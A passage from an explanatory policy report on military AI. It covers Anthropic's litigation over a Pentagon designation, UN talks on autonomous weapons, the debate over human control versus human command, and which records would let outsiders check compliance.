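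On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for doing so (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

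The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the rehearing request was known by early December.

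The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". The episode shows that a customer can escape a supplier's restrictions by buying from someone else. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or how carefully a person must check its advice.

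### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes as "elements for an instrument". They did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding.

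In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The resolution adds political pressure, but it cannot change the consensus rule in Geneva.

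The American position on UN resolutions about military AI has hardened. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first vote on a resolution about these weapons, in 2023, when the United States neither voted against it nor abstained. That resolution asked only for a report on countries' views. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution that arranged informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The assembly also demanded human control over nuclear command systems that year, though nine states, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against.

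The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* by Khaama Press.

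Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

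Both descriptions are fair. The states that oppose a treaty agreed to give the experts a drafting task and a deadline, but they can still block the result in 2028 or accept it only as voluntary guidelines.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia maintain that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and commanders are responsible for the weapons they use. A special treaty could restrict the countries that obey it while others ignore it. A ban would also need a workable definition, and Hepworth and colleagues find no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. They note that China supported a ban in 2018, but on criteria so implausible that hardly any real weapon would have met them.

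Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies but object that it sets no standard for how predictable a weapon must be or what its user must know before launch. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. States could apply these rules on design and use before an attack instead of judging the damage afterwards. They have added such rules before, in the convention's protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, even though general law already covered all of them.

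The supporters have the better argument on clarity, but enforcement would be difficult. A software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not, and an inspector would see no difference from the outside. Hardware sometimes gives better evidence. Some Russian drones, for example, have no radio link.

Even a strong treaty would leave much of the problem unaddressed if it covered only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It would probably exclude Maven and Lavender, which propose targets for people to approve, and most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, because a pilot chooses the target. The informal exchanges on military AI are broader in scope, but states have no comparable mandate there to draft an instrument.

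### Human control and human command

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known standard in these debates. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, but Hepworth and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what the phrase means. The UN experts have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording, like the American "appropriate levels", lets governments agree while interpreting "appropriate" differently.

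Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats command as a matter of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out their orders.

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to find rocket launchers in a valley. Under a strict form of human control, someone examines each launcher and approves each attack. Under human command, the commander might approve one order that allows attacks for two hours, only on launchers and never within a kilometre of a village. If jamming cuts the radio link after ten minutes, the drones have to stop attacking under strict human control but can continue under human command.

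Command makes one person clearly responsible for the order. It is also closer to how armies already work, since a general does not approve every shot. But a human subordinate who finds refugees sheltering beside a launcher can tell that the commander would not want the attack. A drone will hold back only if its software recognises the refugees and treats them as a reason to stop.

Whether an order given in advance is enough human control should depend on the place and the target. It may be enough for drones that intercept other drones over the open sea. In a town, where the situation can change within minutes, such an order would leave the commander responsible for attacks they had no real chance to prevent.

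### What outsiders could check

Most of these rules describe a duty without giving the public a way to check it. The table suggests which records could help.

| Rule | Useful records | What they would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction and precaution | Logs of the sources each reviewer opened, the age of the images and the time spent | Whether the reviewer understood the evidence |
| Proportionality | The estimate of civilian harm before the strike and a casualty review after it | Whether the expected military advantage justified the harm |
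| Directive 3000.09 | The number of reviews and waivers, with test results and conditions | The accuracy of software that only proposes targets |
| Software purchasing rules | A required plan for human oversight | Whether units follow the plan |
| A supplier's restrictions | The contract and records of use | What happens after the military changes supplier |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Design documents, tests and records of software updates | Whether a state has hidden or changed a function |
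| Human command | The original order and a record of where the drones flew and attacked | Whether the commander could have foreseen the result |

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew a detector's weaknesses could exploit them, and a log may reveal an intelligence source. But a military could publish summary figures several months later, such as the number of recommendations, the share reviewers rejected and the range of review times. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the underlying files and report whether the figures were correct.

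Such totals would still not show how many approved targets were wrong. An independent team could estimate that by re-examining a random sample. If it checked 300 targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. One percent of the 13,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck in the first month of the war with Iran would be 130 targets. The team would also need evidence the original reviewers lacked, such as newer images or reports from the ground, or it could repeat their mistakes.
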